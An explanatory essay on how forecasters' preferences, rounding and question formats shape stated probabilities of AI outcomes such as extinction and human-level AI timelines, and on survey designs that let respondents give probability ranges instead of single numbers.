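# Outcome preferences and imprecise probabilities in estimates of AI outcomes

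## Stated probabilities, outcome preferences and why AI questions are hard to check

Researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often ask experts to estimate the probability of events such as machines outperforming people at every task by a given year, or AI causing human extinction. Each answer expresses a subjective probability, meaning one person's degree of belief in an event, given what that person knows. Beliefs about events so far from ordinary experience tend to be rough. A belief that fits a range of probabilities rather than a single one is an imprecise probability. Respondents also tend to have outcome preferences, meaning the extent to which they want an event to happen or not to happen. Psychologists have studied the link between preferences and expectations since the 1930s. The link matters in practice for AI because people cite these estimates in policy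 debates.

### What a stated 10% may contain

Suppose a survey asks a machine-learning researcher for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and she answers 10%. Her answer partly reflects what she believes. She has read the arguments and watched the systems improve, and she thinks the chance of extinction is low but far from negligible.

Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person to state a belief as a number or a range. The simplest is to ask directly. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, describe a more careful procedure that uses a wheel with a grey area. The expert chooses between winning a prize if the wheel stops on grey and winning the same prize if the event occurs. The interviewer then changes the size of the grey area until the expert thinks both options are equally likely to win. If that happens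 when a tenth of the wheel is grey, the expert's subjective probability is 10%. This method doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the prize, so the survey team has to rely on the probability the respondent states.

The respondent gives a round number. If her sense of the probability fits anything from 4% to 15%, she could naturally write either 5% or 10%, even though the second is twice the first. If the survey accepted a range, she would not have to choose.

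The wording of a question also affects the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that gave each respondent one of three questions about the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% when the question gave "future AI advances" as the cause, with or without a limit of 100 years, and 10% when it gave human inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause. Loss of control is arguably the narrower case, since it is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so its probability should be no higher. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers, and the gap could have come from sampling. But the 2022 round of the survey, with far fewer respondents, produced the same 5% and 10% on the two wordings it used, which makes that explanation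 less likely. The paper also cites a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The lower estimates came from people who had first seen example odds for rare events. Researchers who find a large gap between two groups' estimates have to rule out such differences in the questions before attributing the gap to preferences.

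Our respondent presumably does not want humanity to die out, and this preference may affect her estimate. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, define desirability bias, commonly called wishful thinking, as a causal effect in which wanting an outcome raises a person's expectation of it and not wanting it lowers that expectation. If this bias affects her estimate, her 10% is lower than it would be if she had no preference.

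A severity effect, in which people rate a harmful event as more likely because it would be so bad, would move her number the other way. *Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) tested for this effect using a display that made the true probability plain, and found that participants' estimates for a controllable event depended on how good or bad the event would be. Preferences can therefore push estimates of risk up as well as down. "Preference-linked bias" covers both directions, and a 10% estimate alone doesn't show whether it was biased in either direction.

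Because the definition requires a causal effect, a correlation between preferences and forecasts is not enough to establish wishful thinking. Krizan and Windschitl cite Hayes's finding that, in the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Hoover's expected their own candidate to win. Wishful thinking would produce that pattern, but so would voters' knowledge of the candidates, if it shaped both their preferences and their forecasts, or a tendency to favor whoever seems likely to win. The same ambiguity applies to AI. A researcher who gives a high probability of catastrophe and wants development to slow down may have arrived at the probability first and come to want the slowdown as a result.

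### Grading a probability

If the outcome will be known soon, an analyst can start to separate these components by checking what happens. A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about one in ten of the events she gives 10% occurs. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, because a single forecast of 10% is compatible with either result.

To grade individual answers, forecasters use a scoring rule, a formula that measures how close a forecast came to what happened, as Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, explain. The simplest for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score:

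(stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. For example, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability, and subject experts 8.6%, to AI systems performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. A forecast of 2.3% scores (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. A forecast of 8.6% scores about 0.84, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One bad score proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen, but the average over dozens of questions is informative.

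The Brier score has a further property that makes it useful for eliciting beliefs. Suppose the respondent really believes that some event has a 10% chance. If she states 10%, she expects a score of 0.81 one time in ten and 0.01 nine times in ten, which averages 0.09. If she shades her answer down to 2%, the average by her own lights rises to 0.0964, because the small saving when nothing happens does not make up for the larger penalty when the event occurs. If she exaggerates to 30%, it rises to 0.13. In general, someone who believes p and states q expects a score of

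p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

She cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so she gets her best expected score by reporting honestly. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

### Belief and report

The p in that formula is whatever probability the respondent believes, however she came to believe it. Suppose the evidence she has seen supports 20%, but she answers 10%. She may believe 10% because her hope that humanity survives has led her to judge the reassuring arguments too leniently, in which case answering 10% gives her the best expected Brier score. Or she may believe 20% and answer 10% to avoid sounding like an alarmist. A proper scoring rule gives her a reason to correct the second distortion. It does not directly correct the first, though knowing she will be scored may make her think harder.

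Park, Windschitl and colleagues, in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, make the same distinction between an internal belief and the judgement a person communicates, and one of their experiments shows how much the form of an answer can matter. They assigned each of 269 students a basketball team by coin flip and promised a candy bar if that team won. The students then watched footage of a close game, which stopped with ten seconds left and the teams one point apart. Of the students asked to predict the winner, 75.4% picked their own team, compared with 48.9% of those asked which team was more likely to win. If the candy bar had changed what students believed about the teams' chances, the second group should have favoured their own team too. The researchers think people take a request for a prediction as an invitation to give a hunch, which hope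 can influence more easily. Surveys about AI mostly ask for likelihoods, which is mildly reassuring, although the students had little at stake and knew they would see the result within minutes.

Paying people for accuracy is another way to separate what they believe from what they report. *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, a preliminary paper by Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), reports on surveys that asked Americans about future inflation before and after the 2024 presidential election. Some respondents received a flat fee, and others were paid according to the accuracy of their forecasts. Among those on the flat fee, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was large, and it reversed when the presidency changed hands. Payment for accuracy shrank the gap between the two parties' distributions of answers by about 70%. The paper attributes most of the disagreement to "cheap talk", answers that people give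 to express loyalty because being wrong has no consequences for them, and treats the remainder as consistent with motivated belief. The 70% may somewhat overstate the insincere share, since people paid for accuracy may also put more effort into their forecasts.

In other cases, the bias seems at least partly sincere. *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie* (Graham and Yair, 2022) used several techniques, including opportunities to bet, to test whether people who say that fraud decided the 2020 election believe it. Nearly all of them appeared to. *Not by desire alone*, a paper on the causes of desirability bias, cites experiments in which the bias persisted despite a reward of up to $50 for accuracy, which is hard to explain by misreporting alone. The balance between sincere and insincere bias evidently varies with the subject, so none of these results gives a percentage that can be applied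 to AI.

### Why AI outcomes are hard to check

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to use the result. When the Forecasting Research Institute assessed the 2022 tournament, only 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, all of them short-term. The institute found no significant correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, so the early results could not settle whose estimates of extinction to prefer. Statisticians can sometimes correct an expert's answers by modelling the errors in her earlier ones, but as Falconer and colleagues note, this requires past estimates whose true values are known. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay, argues that extinction from AI has no reference class, meaning no set of similar past events from which to calculate a base rate, and no trustworthy model from which to deduce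 a probability. Its authors do not think forecasters intend to mislead, though a belief can be biased without that intention.

Extinction also undermines the scoring rule, which rewards honest forecasts on ordinary questions. *Is it so much to ask*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats a complaint that some users of Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, have joked about betting low on extinction questions because they will get no score if everyone is dead. If a forecaster believes the probability of extinction is p but states q, and the case in which extinction happens is left out, the expected Brier score is (1 − p)q². Lower Brier scores are better, so the forecaster does best by stating zero, whatever they believe.

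Desires may also bias estimates more when nobody can check them. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that desires bias people less when they expect someone to compare their judgement with the truth, because they do not want to be badly wrong. In the 2022 tournament, the strongest proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts over long horizons but not over short ones. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, see this as a sign of the same effect, with forecasters searching more for confirming evidence when embarrassing feedback was less likely. Here the suspected bias is toward higher risk. The pattern is consistent with bias but does not establish it, because people who sincerely think that the dangerous systems are decades away would make the same forecasts.

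Another difficulty is that many of the people who answer these questions help to determine the outcome. Psychologists who test for desirability bias normally avoid such cases. Krizan and Windschitl point out that a runner who badly wants to win will train harder, and can properly raise her estimate of winning for that reason. *The desirability bias in predictions under aleatory and epistemic uncertainty* (2022) accordingly reserves the term for an "unwarranted" influence of desire on expectation. An engineer who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe, and works on preventing one, can justify some of her optimism in the same way. How much she can justify depends on how much her work can change the result, and most respondents probably can't change it much individually. Their combined decisions can have a larger effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026),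 the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and the technology's developers help to determine how fast it progresses.

Respondents may also have a stake in the answer they give, separate from any stake in the event itself. Someone who holds shares in an AI company has a reason to hope that regulators think the risk is small. Someone whose organisation raises money to reduce the risk has a reason to hope that donors think it is large. A public figure who has defended a number for years, high or low, would be embarrassed to abandon it. Anonymity would remove the embarrassment but not the financial interests. Having any of these motives is only weak evidence that a respondent's estimate has shifted.

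People may also adjust their stated probabilities to suit an audience without meaning to. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, described talking to people who seemed likely to find high probabilities of transformative AI off-putting. After two such conversations, the commenter noticed that they had unintentionally given uncharacteristically low probabilities for the next ten years. This is one person's recollection, but a survey respondent in the same position could truthfully tell a survey team that she was trying to be honest and still give a number that depended on who was listening.

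## Letting respondents answer imprecisely

The machine-learning researcher in the earlier example had only a rough sense of the chance of extinction, somewhere between 4% and 15%. A range like this, with a lower and an upper probability for one event, is called a probability interval. If a survey accepts only a single number and she enters 10%, readers of the data can't distinguish her from a colleague who weighed the arguments and settled firmly on 10%. Her imprecision also leaves room for bias. She could answer 5% instead of 10% because she hopes the danger is small, and still feel that she had reported what she believes.

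Economists have developed survey questions that let households and firms answer with a range. The best-known surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked for single numbers, and their results show that the form of a question can change the answers substantially.

### A percent chance and two follow-up questions

Interviewers for the Health and Retirement Study, a national survey of older Americans, have asked respondents for percent chances since 1992. If someone answers with a range, the interviewer normally asks for a single value. In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (2019), Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari describe questions they added to the 2016 round to learn what those single values leave out. They focused mainly on dementia because they expected many people to have only a rough idea of their risk, since no tool gives a healthy person an individual estimate.

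The interviewer began with the usual question, which asked respondents for the percent chance that they would ever develop dementia. The interviewer then said that people sometimes give exact answers and sometimes round or approximate, and asked which the respondent had done. Respondents who said their answer was exact went on to the next topic. For those who said they had rounded, the interviewer repeated the question, asked them not to round this time, and let them give a range if they were uncertain, such as "between 30 and 40 percent". A respondent who first said 30 might now say 28, 20 to 40, or 30 again.

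When a respondent volunteered a range instead of a single number, the interviewer recorded it and then asked for the one value they would choose if they had to. When a respondent said "don't know", the interviewer asked whether they were uncertain about the chances or meant something else, and invited those who were uncertain about the chances to give a range.

The journal version of *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (2022) analyses the answers of 1,255 people without a dementia diagnosis. About 35% said their first answer was exact. Another 14% had rounded and could give a precise figure when asked again, so almost a third of the people with precise probabilities had rounded at first. The largest group, about 47%, held imprecise probabilities. The other 4% fit no category. Related questions about buying long-term care insurance and entering a nursing home gave similar shares, and over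 60% of respondents were imprecise on at least one question. The median range was 20 percentage points wide, and at least a tenth of the ranges covered 80 points or more.

Only about 6.5% of respondents gave a range before anyone offered them the option. Most people with a rough belief will evidently give a single number if the question calls for one, so a survey team can't infer from single-number answers that its respondents hold precise beliefs.

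Lack of information seems to explain the imprecise answers better than confusion about probability does. More educated respondents were less likely to round and more likely to give a range, and a measure of cognitive ability had no significant association with the type of answer. When interviewers asked people for the chance that they would buy long-term care insurance, 42% gave imprecise answers. The share fell to 25% when people had to suppose that they would never develop dementia, and to 17% when they had to suppose that they would. Their original answers were imprecise partly because they didn't know whether they would develop dementia. The chance of an AI catastrophe also depends on several unknowns, including how fast the technology advances and how governments respond, and respondents might give narrower ranges if a survey asked them to assume a particular outcome for one or two of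 these.

### First answers and second answers

Of the 442 people who gave a single figure and then a range, 31% gave a range that did not contain the figure. About half of those figures were more than 10 points outside the range. Of the 78 who volunteered a range and then had to choose a single value, over 90% chose one inside their range. This difference may be because people who chose to start with a range thought about the question more carefully, but it still gives some reason to ask for the range first.

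The first answers also tended toward the middle of the scale, too high for people who later settled on very small probabilities and too low for those who settled on large ones. People whose considered answer was 80% had first said 62% on average, though the confidence interval runs from about 7% to 100%. Some of this shift is unavoidable on a scale with ends, because a person whose considered answer is zero can only have erred upward. Small probabilities matter most in surveys about AI extinction, and a quick first answer may overstate them for reasons unrelated to fear.

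Giustinelli and her co-authors treat the second answer as the true belief and the first as a hasty approximation. They acknowledge that they cannot observe what people were thinking, and that the follow-up questions may have led some respondents to reflect and change their minds. The estimate of 47% could be too low or too high. Respondents who called their answer exact were never offered a range, and some of them might have given one. Others may have given a range mainly because the interviewer had just suggested it, although the researchers chose neutral wording to avoid steering them.

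### Round numbers

Researchers have long suspected that respondents' beliefs are imprecise, because answers to percent-chance questions cluster at multiples of 5 and 10, especially at 0, 50 and 100. In the dementia study, 233 of the 1,255 respondents first answered exactly 50. Someone might round to make conversation simpler, as people do when they say a train takes half an hour, or because no more exact number would reflect what they believe. Both reasons can produce the same answer, so the follow-up questions are meant to tell them apart.

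People asked to stop rounding mostly still give round numbers. Of the 180 respondents who admitted to rounding and then gave a precise figure, 176 gave a multiple of 5 the first time and 175 did so the second time. Many changed their answer, typically from 0, 50 or 100 to another multiple of ten, but hardly anyone gave a number like 28. An analyst therefore can't tell how precise a belief is from how round the number is.

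In the dementia data, 48% of the people who first answered 50 went on to give a range, compared with 54% of those who started with a number other than 0 or 50. The median range was 20 points wide in both groups. These results do not support the proposal by some psychologists that "50%" is often a way of saying "I have no idea". People who answered zero were unusual, since 73% of them said they meant exactly zero. Other topics may differ. A person asked about her own health has at least her family history to go on, while someone with no view about artificial intelligence might well answer 50.

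Rounding distorts estimates most near the ends of the scale. Rounding 48% to 50% changes an estimate little, but rounding 3% to 5% raises it by two-thirds, and rounding 0.4% to 0 removes from the data a risk the respondent takes seriously. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports median answers of 5% and 10% to the extinction questions, values where one would expect rounded answers to cluster. The gap between these medians could come partly from respondents whose beliefs differed only slightly but who rounded to different numbers.

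### A choice between a number and a range

The ifo Institute, a German economic research institute that has surveyed businesses since 1949, uses a more direct method. In 2013 it began asking manufacturing managers, at the start of each quarter, for the probability that their firm's sales would increase during that quarter. *Uncertainty is More Than Risk* (2020), by Bachmann, Carstensen and colleagues, describes the form. It offers two kinds of answer side by side, so managers can give a range without first having to say that they rounded. They can enter one percentage or complete the line "Probability lies between … % and … %". The "don't know" box is ticked by default and clears when the manager enters a number.

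The researchers analysed more than 4,600 answers from 569 firms over nearly five years. In 18% of the answers the manager was certain, usually that sales would not increase. Of the other answers, 28% were ranges. But 76% of the 422 firms that answered at least five times gave a range at least once. A firm that gave a range in one quarter had a 45% chance of giving another in the next, so a single survey would miss most of the managers who sometimes think in ranges. The average range was 17 percentage points wide, close to the typical width in the dementia study.

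The difference between the 28% here and the 47% in the dementia study does not show which method is better at finding imprecise beliefs. Managers forecasting their own firm's sales for the next three months can consult order books and last year's figures, so one would expect them to give fewer ranges under either method.

The ifo Institute also asked firms in 2018 why they would choose a range. Nearly two-thirds said they would if they expected an unusual quarter, and roughly half if their business environment had changed a lot. Firms that often gave ranges were as likely as others to have a routine quantitative planning process, which again suggests that ranges do not come from people who struggle with numbers. These firms did not forecast better, and the midpoints of the ranges were about as badly calibrated as the single probabilities. Letting respondents give a range records their beliefs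 more faithfully, but may not make those beliefs more accurate.

About 40% of the firms said that they would choose a range when they were being particularly cautious, and Bachmann and his co-authors point out that such an answer can reflect what a firm is trying to achieve as well as what it expects. Ranges also became more common as the sales outlook worsened, and their midpoints averaged 39%, against 45% for single probabilities. These figures are consistent with an influence of preferences but don't establish one. Bad news can make the future both less promising and harder to predict, so a manager with no stake in the outcome might have answered in the same way. Still, a survey team should not assume that the choice of a range is unrelated to preferences. If people who dread an outcome are more likely to answer with a range, an analyst who discards the ranges, or replaces them with midpoints,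 will change how much weight their views carry.

The institute has used the same format for one-off events. According to Bachmann, Carstensen and colleagues in *The Quantitative Expectations Module of the ifo Business Survey*, the institute asked firms in December 2018 for the probability that Britain would leave the European Union without a deal, and in July 2020 for the probability that the pandemic would permanently change their business model. A survey team could ask about AI in the same format.

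### Ranges for numbers and dates

In other methods, respondents give a range of values instead of a range of probabilities. A respondent who is 80% confident that human-level AI will arrive between 2030 and 2060 has given a quantity interval, which is a range for an unknown number or date. Quantity intervals are easy to confuse with probability intervals, but even a wide quantity interval is compatible with precise probabilities. For example, someone about to toss a fair coin 100 times knows the exact probability of each possible number of heads, but can be only about 91% confident that the number will fall between 42 and 58.

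In the usual three-point version, an expert gives a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, and the researcher fixes the confidence level in advance, often at 80% or 90%. Experts' intervals tend to be too narrow, so the truth falls outside them more often than the confidence level implies. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tested a four-step version (the abstract is quoted in Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence*). The expert gives the lowest realistic value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally states how confident she is that the interval contains the truth, instead of working to a level set by the researcher. For the arrival of human-level AI, she might answer 2030, 2060, 2040 and 70%.

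The team tried the procedure with 45 epidemiologists and public health experts, in two studies of disease rates, and with 34 ecologists and biologists, in a study of marine invertebrate populations. Pooled over the three studies, 80% intervals contained the true value 68.1% of the time, an overconfidence of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). The researchers describe this as a substantial improvement on earlier studies, but the comparison is fairly weak because those studies involved different experts and questions. Two of the three studies compared the procedures directly, and the four-step version did better by 0.61 standard deviations. The confidence interval, 0.04 to 1.18, only just excludes zero, so the four-step question probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

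It could plausibly help for two reasons. Hu and Simmons (2023) cite Soll and Klayman's finding that people are slightly less overconfident when they give the lower and upper bounds separately than when they give a range in one go. They search their memory once for each bound, and the second search may turn up evidence that the first one missed. Letting people name their own confidence level may also help, because they are bad at fitting a range to a level someone else has set. Budescu and Du (2007) found that people's 90% intervals were too narrow, their 70% intervals were about right, and their 50% intervals were too wide.

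Hu and Simmons discuss a more demanding remedy, which is to ask the respondent for a whole probability distribution. For a date, the survey might list periods such as 2027–2030 and 2031–2040, ending with "later or never", and ask her to divide 100% among them. Some tools let her draw a curve instead, and one of the staff surveys on AI used such a tool. Because she has to give a figure for every period, she finds it harder to ignore those she would not have thought to mention. She can also express beliefs that a single interval would not show, for instance that human-level AI will come either within ten years or not for a very long time.

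A distribution records more than an interval does, but it also requires more precision. The curve a respondent draws implies an exact probability of arrival by each year on the axis. If her judgment about arrival by 2040 is consistent with any probability from 20% to 50%, a single curve can't show that range. She would have to draw two curves, one for the earliest timing she finds credible and one for the latest.

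### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask for a few points on such a curve, and the analyst fills in the rest. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers, in the first of a series of surveys connected with AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. They asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents gave the number of years until the chance of arrival would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years version, they gave the chance of arrival within 10, 25 and 50 years. The team then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points.

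Answers to both versions describe the same curve. A researcher who thinks there is an even chance of arrival within 25 years can write "25 years" next to 50% in the first version or "50%" next to 25 years in the second. If people had precise beliefs and answered carefully, the version they received would make no difference on average. But average answers differed between the versions on every prediction question in the 2016 survey, and also in the pilot studies.

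In the 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, people who received fixed years put the even-odds date for high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while those who received fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. The survey software assigned the versions at random, so differences between the respondents can hardly explain a gap that large. By comparison, the combined estimate moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The format does not explain that shift, since even the 34-year estimate from the fixed-years version is shorter than the 2022 survey's combined estimate of 37 years. But the absolute dates are much less certain than the trend. The survey team knows of no evidence that either version is more accurate, and gives them equal weight.

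Nobody has established why the gap arises. Respondents may treat the years on the form as a hint about the plausible time scale and spread their percentages across those dates. The fixed-probabilities version also doesn't work for some people who think the milestone may never arrive. Someone who gives a 20% chance to "never" can't name a year by which the chance of arrival reaches 90%. Some respondents in 2023 wrote "never" or "infinity", and the team entered these answers as 100 million years. Others may have written a large but ordinary number to get past the question, which would make their curves place the milestone too early.

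We would expect a gap of this kind if many respondents have no curve in mind and construct one from whatever the form supplies. The gap is therefore consistent with imprecise beliefs, but it does not measure imprecision, because respondents with definite views who hurried through the survey could also have produced it.

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would first have subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel from a point of view of its own. One version of the question gave fixed dates and asked for probabilities, and the other gave fixed probabilities and asked for dates. After fitting a curve to each person's answers, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the median dates from the two versions (p = 0.882).

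The result shows that the effect does not appear everywhere, but it does not overturn the earlier findings, which came from different questions about machine capabilities. The unfitted answers also leave some doubt that the two versions were equivalent, because the curves can agree in the middle and still be distorted at the far end. Among the AI researchers who received fixed dates, the median chance of subjective experience by 2100 was 70%. Among those who received fixed probabilities, the median year for a 90% chance was also 2100. The gap was wider for the public, whose median chance by 2100 was 60% in the first version, while their median year for a 90% chance was 2075 in the second. Dreksler and her co-authors note that the fixed-probabilities version did not let people choose "never", which may have made those forecasts too early. Many people would have needed that option, since in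 a separate question the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience.

### Tasks, occupations and lists of outcomes

The largest effect in the AI Impacts surveys may come from asking about occupations instead of tasks. In 2023, most respondents were asked about machines that could do every task. A smaller group was asked about the full automation of labour, which the survey defined as the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. But the even-odds date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found a gap of more than sixty years.

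The questions also differed in ways other than asking about tasks or occupations. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a particular surgeon's work may make full automation seem further off than thinking about "tasks" in general. The survey team also suspects that some people read the question about occupations as asking when employers would replace their workers, although the instructions were to consider only what was feasible. Unless someone varies these features one at a time, we can't tell how much each contributes to the gap of sixty or seventy years.

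Listing other outcomes also seems to affect estimates. In the 2023 survey, nearly all respondents were asked to suppose that high-level machine intelligence exists and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst category was 9%. When respondents were asked directly about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, without a list of other outcomes, the mean was between 14% and 19%, depending on the wording. If anything, one would expect a higher mean on the list question, because it assumes the technology exists and its worst category is broader. Perhaps respondents gave the worst category less because they also had to assign probabilities to four others. The medians differed little, at 5% on the list question and 5% or 10% on the direct questions, so the difference in means comes mostly from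 people with high estimates.

### Percentages and odds

The largest effect of format appeared in a Forecasting Research Institute experiment by Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates' answers to extinction questions differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. Six orders of magnitude is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. A 5% risk would make AI one of the most urgent problems in the world, while a risk of 1 in 20 million would make it negligible.

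*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests that a similar effect might apply to AI researchers to some degree, though expertise and training in mathematics might reduce it. It also reports that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates than others, which makes it less likely that seeing a few example odds would lower those estimates a millionfold.

It is also unclear how the change of format affected the answers. People who saw example odds for rare events got a new unit and a set of comparisons at the same time. The unit could matter because people tend to give percentages as whole numbers. On a form that accepts only integers, someone who believes the chance is 1 in 50,000 has to answer either 0% or 1%, which is 500 times too high. The comparisons could matter too. People who read that a certain kind of accident has odds of one in several million may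 realise that they had been using 1% to mean "very unlikely", in which case their low answers could be better estimates. But they may also take the examples as a hint that the researcher expects a tiny number, and answer accordingly.

If a respondent's answer can move from 5% to 1 in 20 million without any new information about AI, neither 5% nor a range of 4% to 15% would have described her belief. She may have only a sense that extinction is unlikely, which any small number would fit. Giving a range on a percentage scale lets respondents report only the imprecision they can notice.

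### Predicting what the panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked members of its expert panel to predict what share of the panellists will pick a given scenario of AI progress as the best match for what has happened. AI progress is hard to define in a way that settles every dispute, but votes are easy to count, so forecasters know that their answers will eventually be scored.

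The predicted share looks like a probability, and readers can easily take it for one. Suppose that a forecaster gives the scenario of rapid progress a probability p, and expects a share a of the panel to pick it if it happens and a share b to pick it if it does not. Her best prediction of the share is

pa + (1 − p)b

The predicted share equals p for every value of p only if the panel is certain to judge unanimously and correctly, so that a is 1 and b is 0. Experts rarely agree that well. Suppose nine panellists in ten would recognise rapid progress if it had occurred (a = 0.9), and one in ten would see it if it had not (b = 0.1). A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 1% chance should then predict a share of 10.8%. Someone who reads that figure as a probability will think she considers rapid progress more than ten times as likely as she does.

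Panellists with different beliefs can also give the same share. One may think there is a 25% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone picks the rapid scenario, and that otherwise nobody will. Another may be sure that the evidence will be mixed and that a quarter of the panel will pick the rapid scenario. Both would answer 25%, although the second sees almost no chance that rapid progress will be obvious. To get a probability, the institute would have to ask for one separately, such as the chance that more than half of the panel will pick the rapid scenario.

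### Which formats have room for an imprecise answer

Of these formats, only the follow-up questions in the Health and Retirement Study and the ifo Institute's choice between a number and a range let respondents state an imprecise probability directly. With either, the researcher in the first example could answer "4% to 15%". The ifo format is shorter and suits an online survey. The follow-up format takes longer, but it also yields the single number the respondent would have given in an ordinary survey, so analysts can compare it with older data.

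With the four-step question and the drawn distribution, a respondent can say that she is unsure when something will happen, but not that she is unsure of the probability, unless the unknown quantity is a frequency, such as the share of firms that will suffer a serious AI accident next year. Dreksler and colleagues also asked people to rate their confidence in their forecasts, and the median rating among AI researchers was 51 on a scale of 0 to 100. A respondent can use such a rating to warn that her forecast is rough, but there is no agreed way to convert a rating of 51 into a lower and an upper probability.

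Fixed years, fixed probabilities, odds and predicted shares all require single numbers. In a few places, the AI Impacts survey offered ready-made bands, such as "even chance" for 40% to 60%. A band shows roughly where an answer lies, but a respondent who means exactly 50% would tick the same box as one who means anything from 40% to 60%, and no box fits a respondent who means 20% to 60%. At least one of the 2023 respondents seems to have wanted to give a less precise answer than the form allowed. The survey team lists "<20" among the answers it had to clean before analysis, and it recorded that answer as 20.

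## What a probability interval means, and how intervals are scored and combined

A respondent who answers "5% to 20%" can mean several different things. Which one she means determines whether anyone can score the answer once the outcome is known, and how an analyst should combine it with other people's answers.

### Prices for buying and selling

The most exact account treats the interval as a pair of betting prices. It extends an older idea about single numbers, which Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's *Scoring imprecise credences* traces to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti. On that older view, a person's probability for an event is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

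Peter Walley, a statistician who published a book on imprecise probabilities in 1991, let the prices at which a person would buy and sell a bet differ. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if an event happens. The person's lower probability is the highest price she would pay for the ticket, as a fraction of the payout, and her upper probability is the lowest price at which she would sell it. An interval of "5% to 20%" means that she would buy at $5 or less, sell at $20 or more, and do neither at $12. Someone with a precise probability of 12% would be willing to either buy or sell at $12.

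Limited evidence can justify a gap between the highest price at which you would buy a bet and the lowest price at which you would sell it. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler describe an urn of ten balls, three of which you know to be red, while you know nothing about the colours of the other seven. A ticket that pays $100 if you draw a red ball is worth at least $30, and nothing you know supports a higher price. You also have no grounds for selling it below $100, since all ten balls could be red. Your probability interval for drawing red therefore runs from 30% to 100%. If you then learned that two of the seven were blue, the upper end would fall to 80%.

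The account has limits in practice. Bookmakers sell bets for more than they think they are worth, so a gap between prices can come from a wish for profit rather than thin evidence. As with the prize wheel, nobody could collect winnings from a bet on human extinction, so a respondent can only imagine the prices she would accept.

### Uncertainty about one probability, and expected changes of mind

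Many respondents probably think instead that there is one correct probability and aren't sure what it is, like a person holding a coin of unknown bias. If such a respondent can say how likely each candidate value is, her range adds nothing to her forecast of a single event. Suppose she thinks every value from 5% to 20% is equally likely to be correct. Her probability of the event is then the average, 12.5%, and she should be willing to buy or sell the $100 ticket at $12.50. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities*, a paper about a medical expert system, cites a proof of this by Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen, which implies that the system should ignore the imprecision and use the mean when it processes one patient's case.

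The spread does matter when the same unknown probability governs several events. Suppose two AI companies face the same chance of a serious accident, which is equally likely to be any value from 5% to 20%, and an accident at one would not cause an accident at the other. The chance that both have an accident is 1.75%. If the shared chance were known to be 12.5%, the midpoint, it would be 1.56%. The first figure is higher because an accident at one company is evidence that the shared chance is high.

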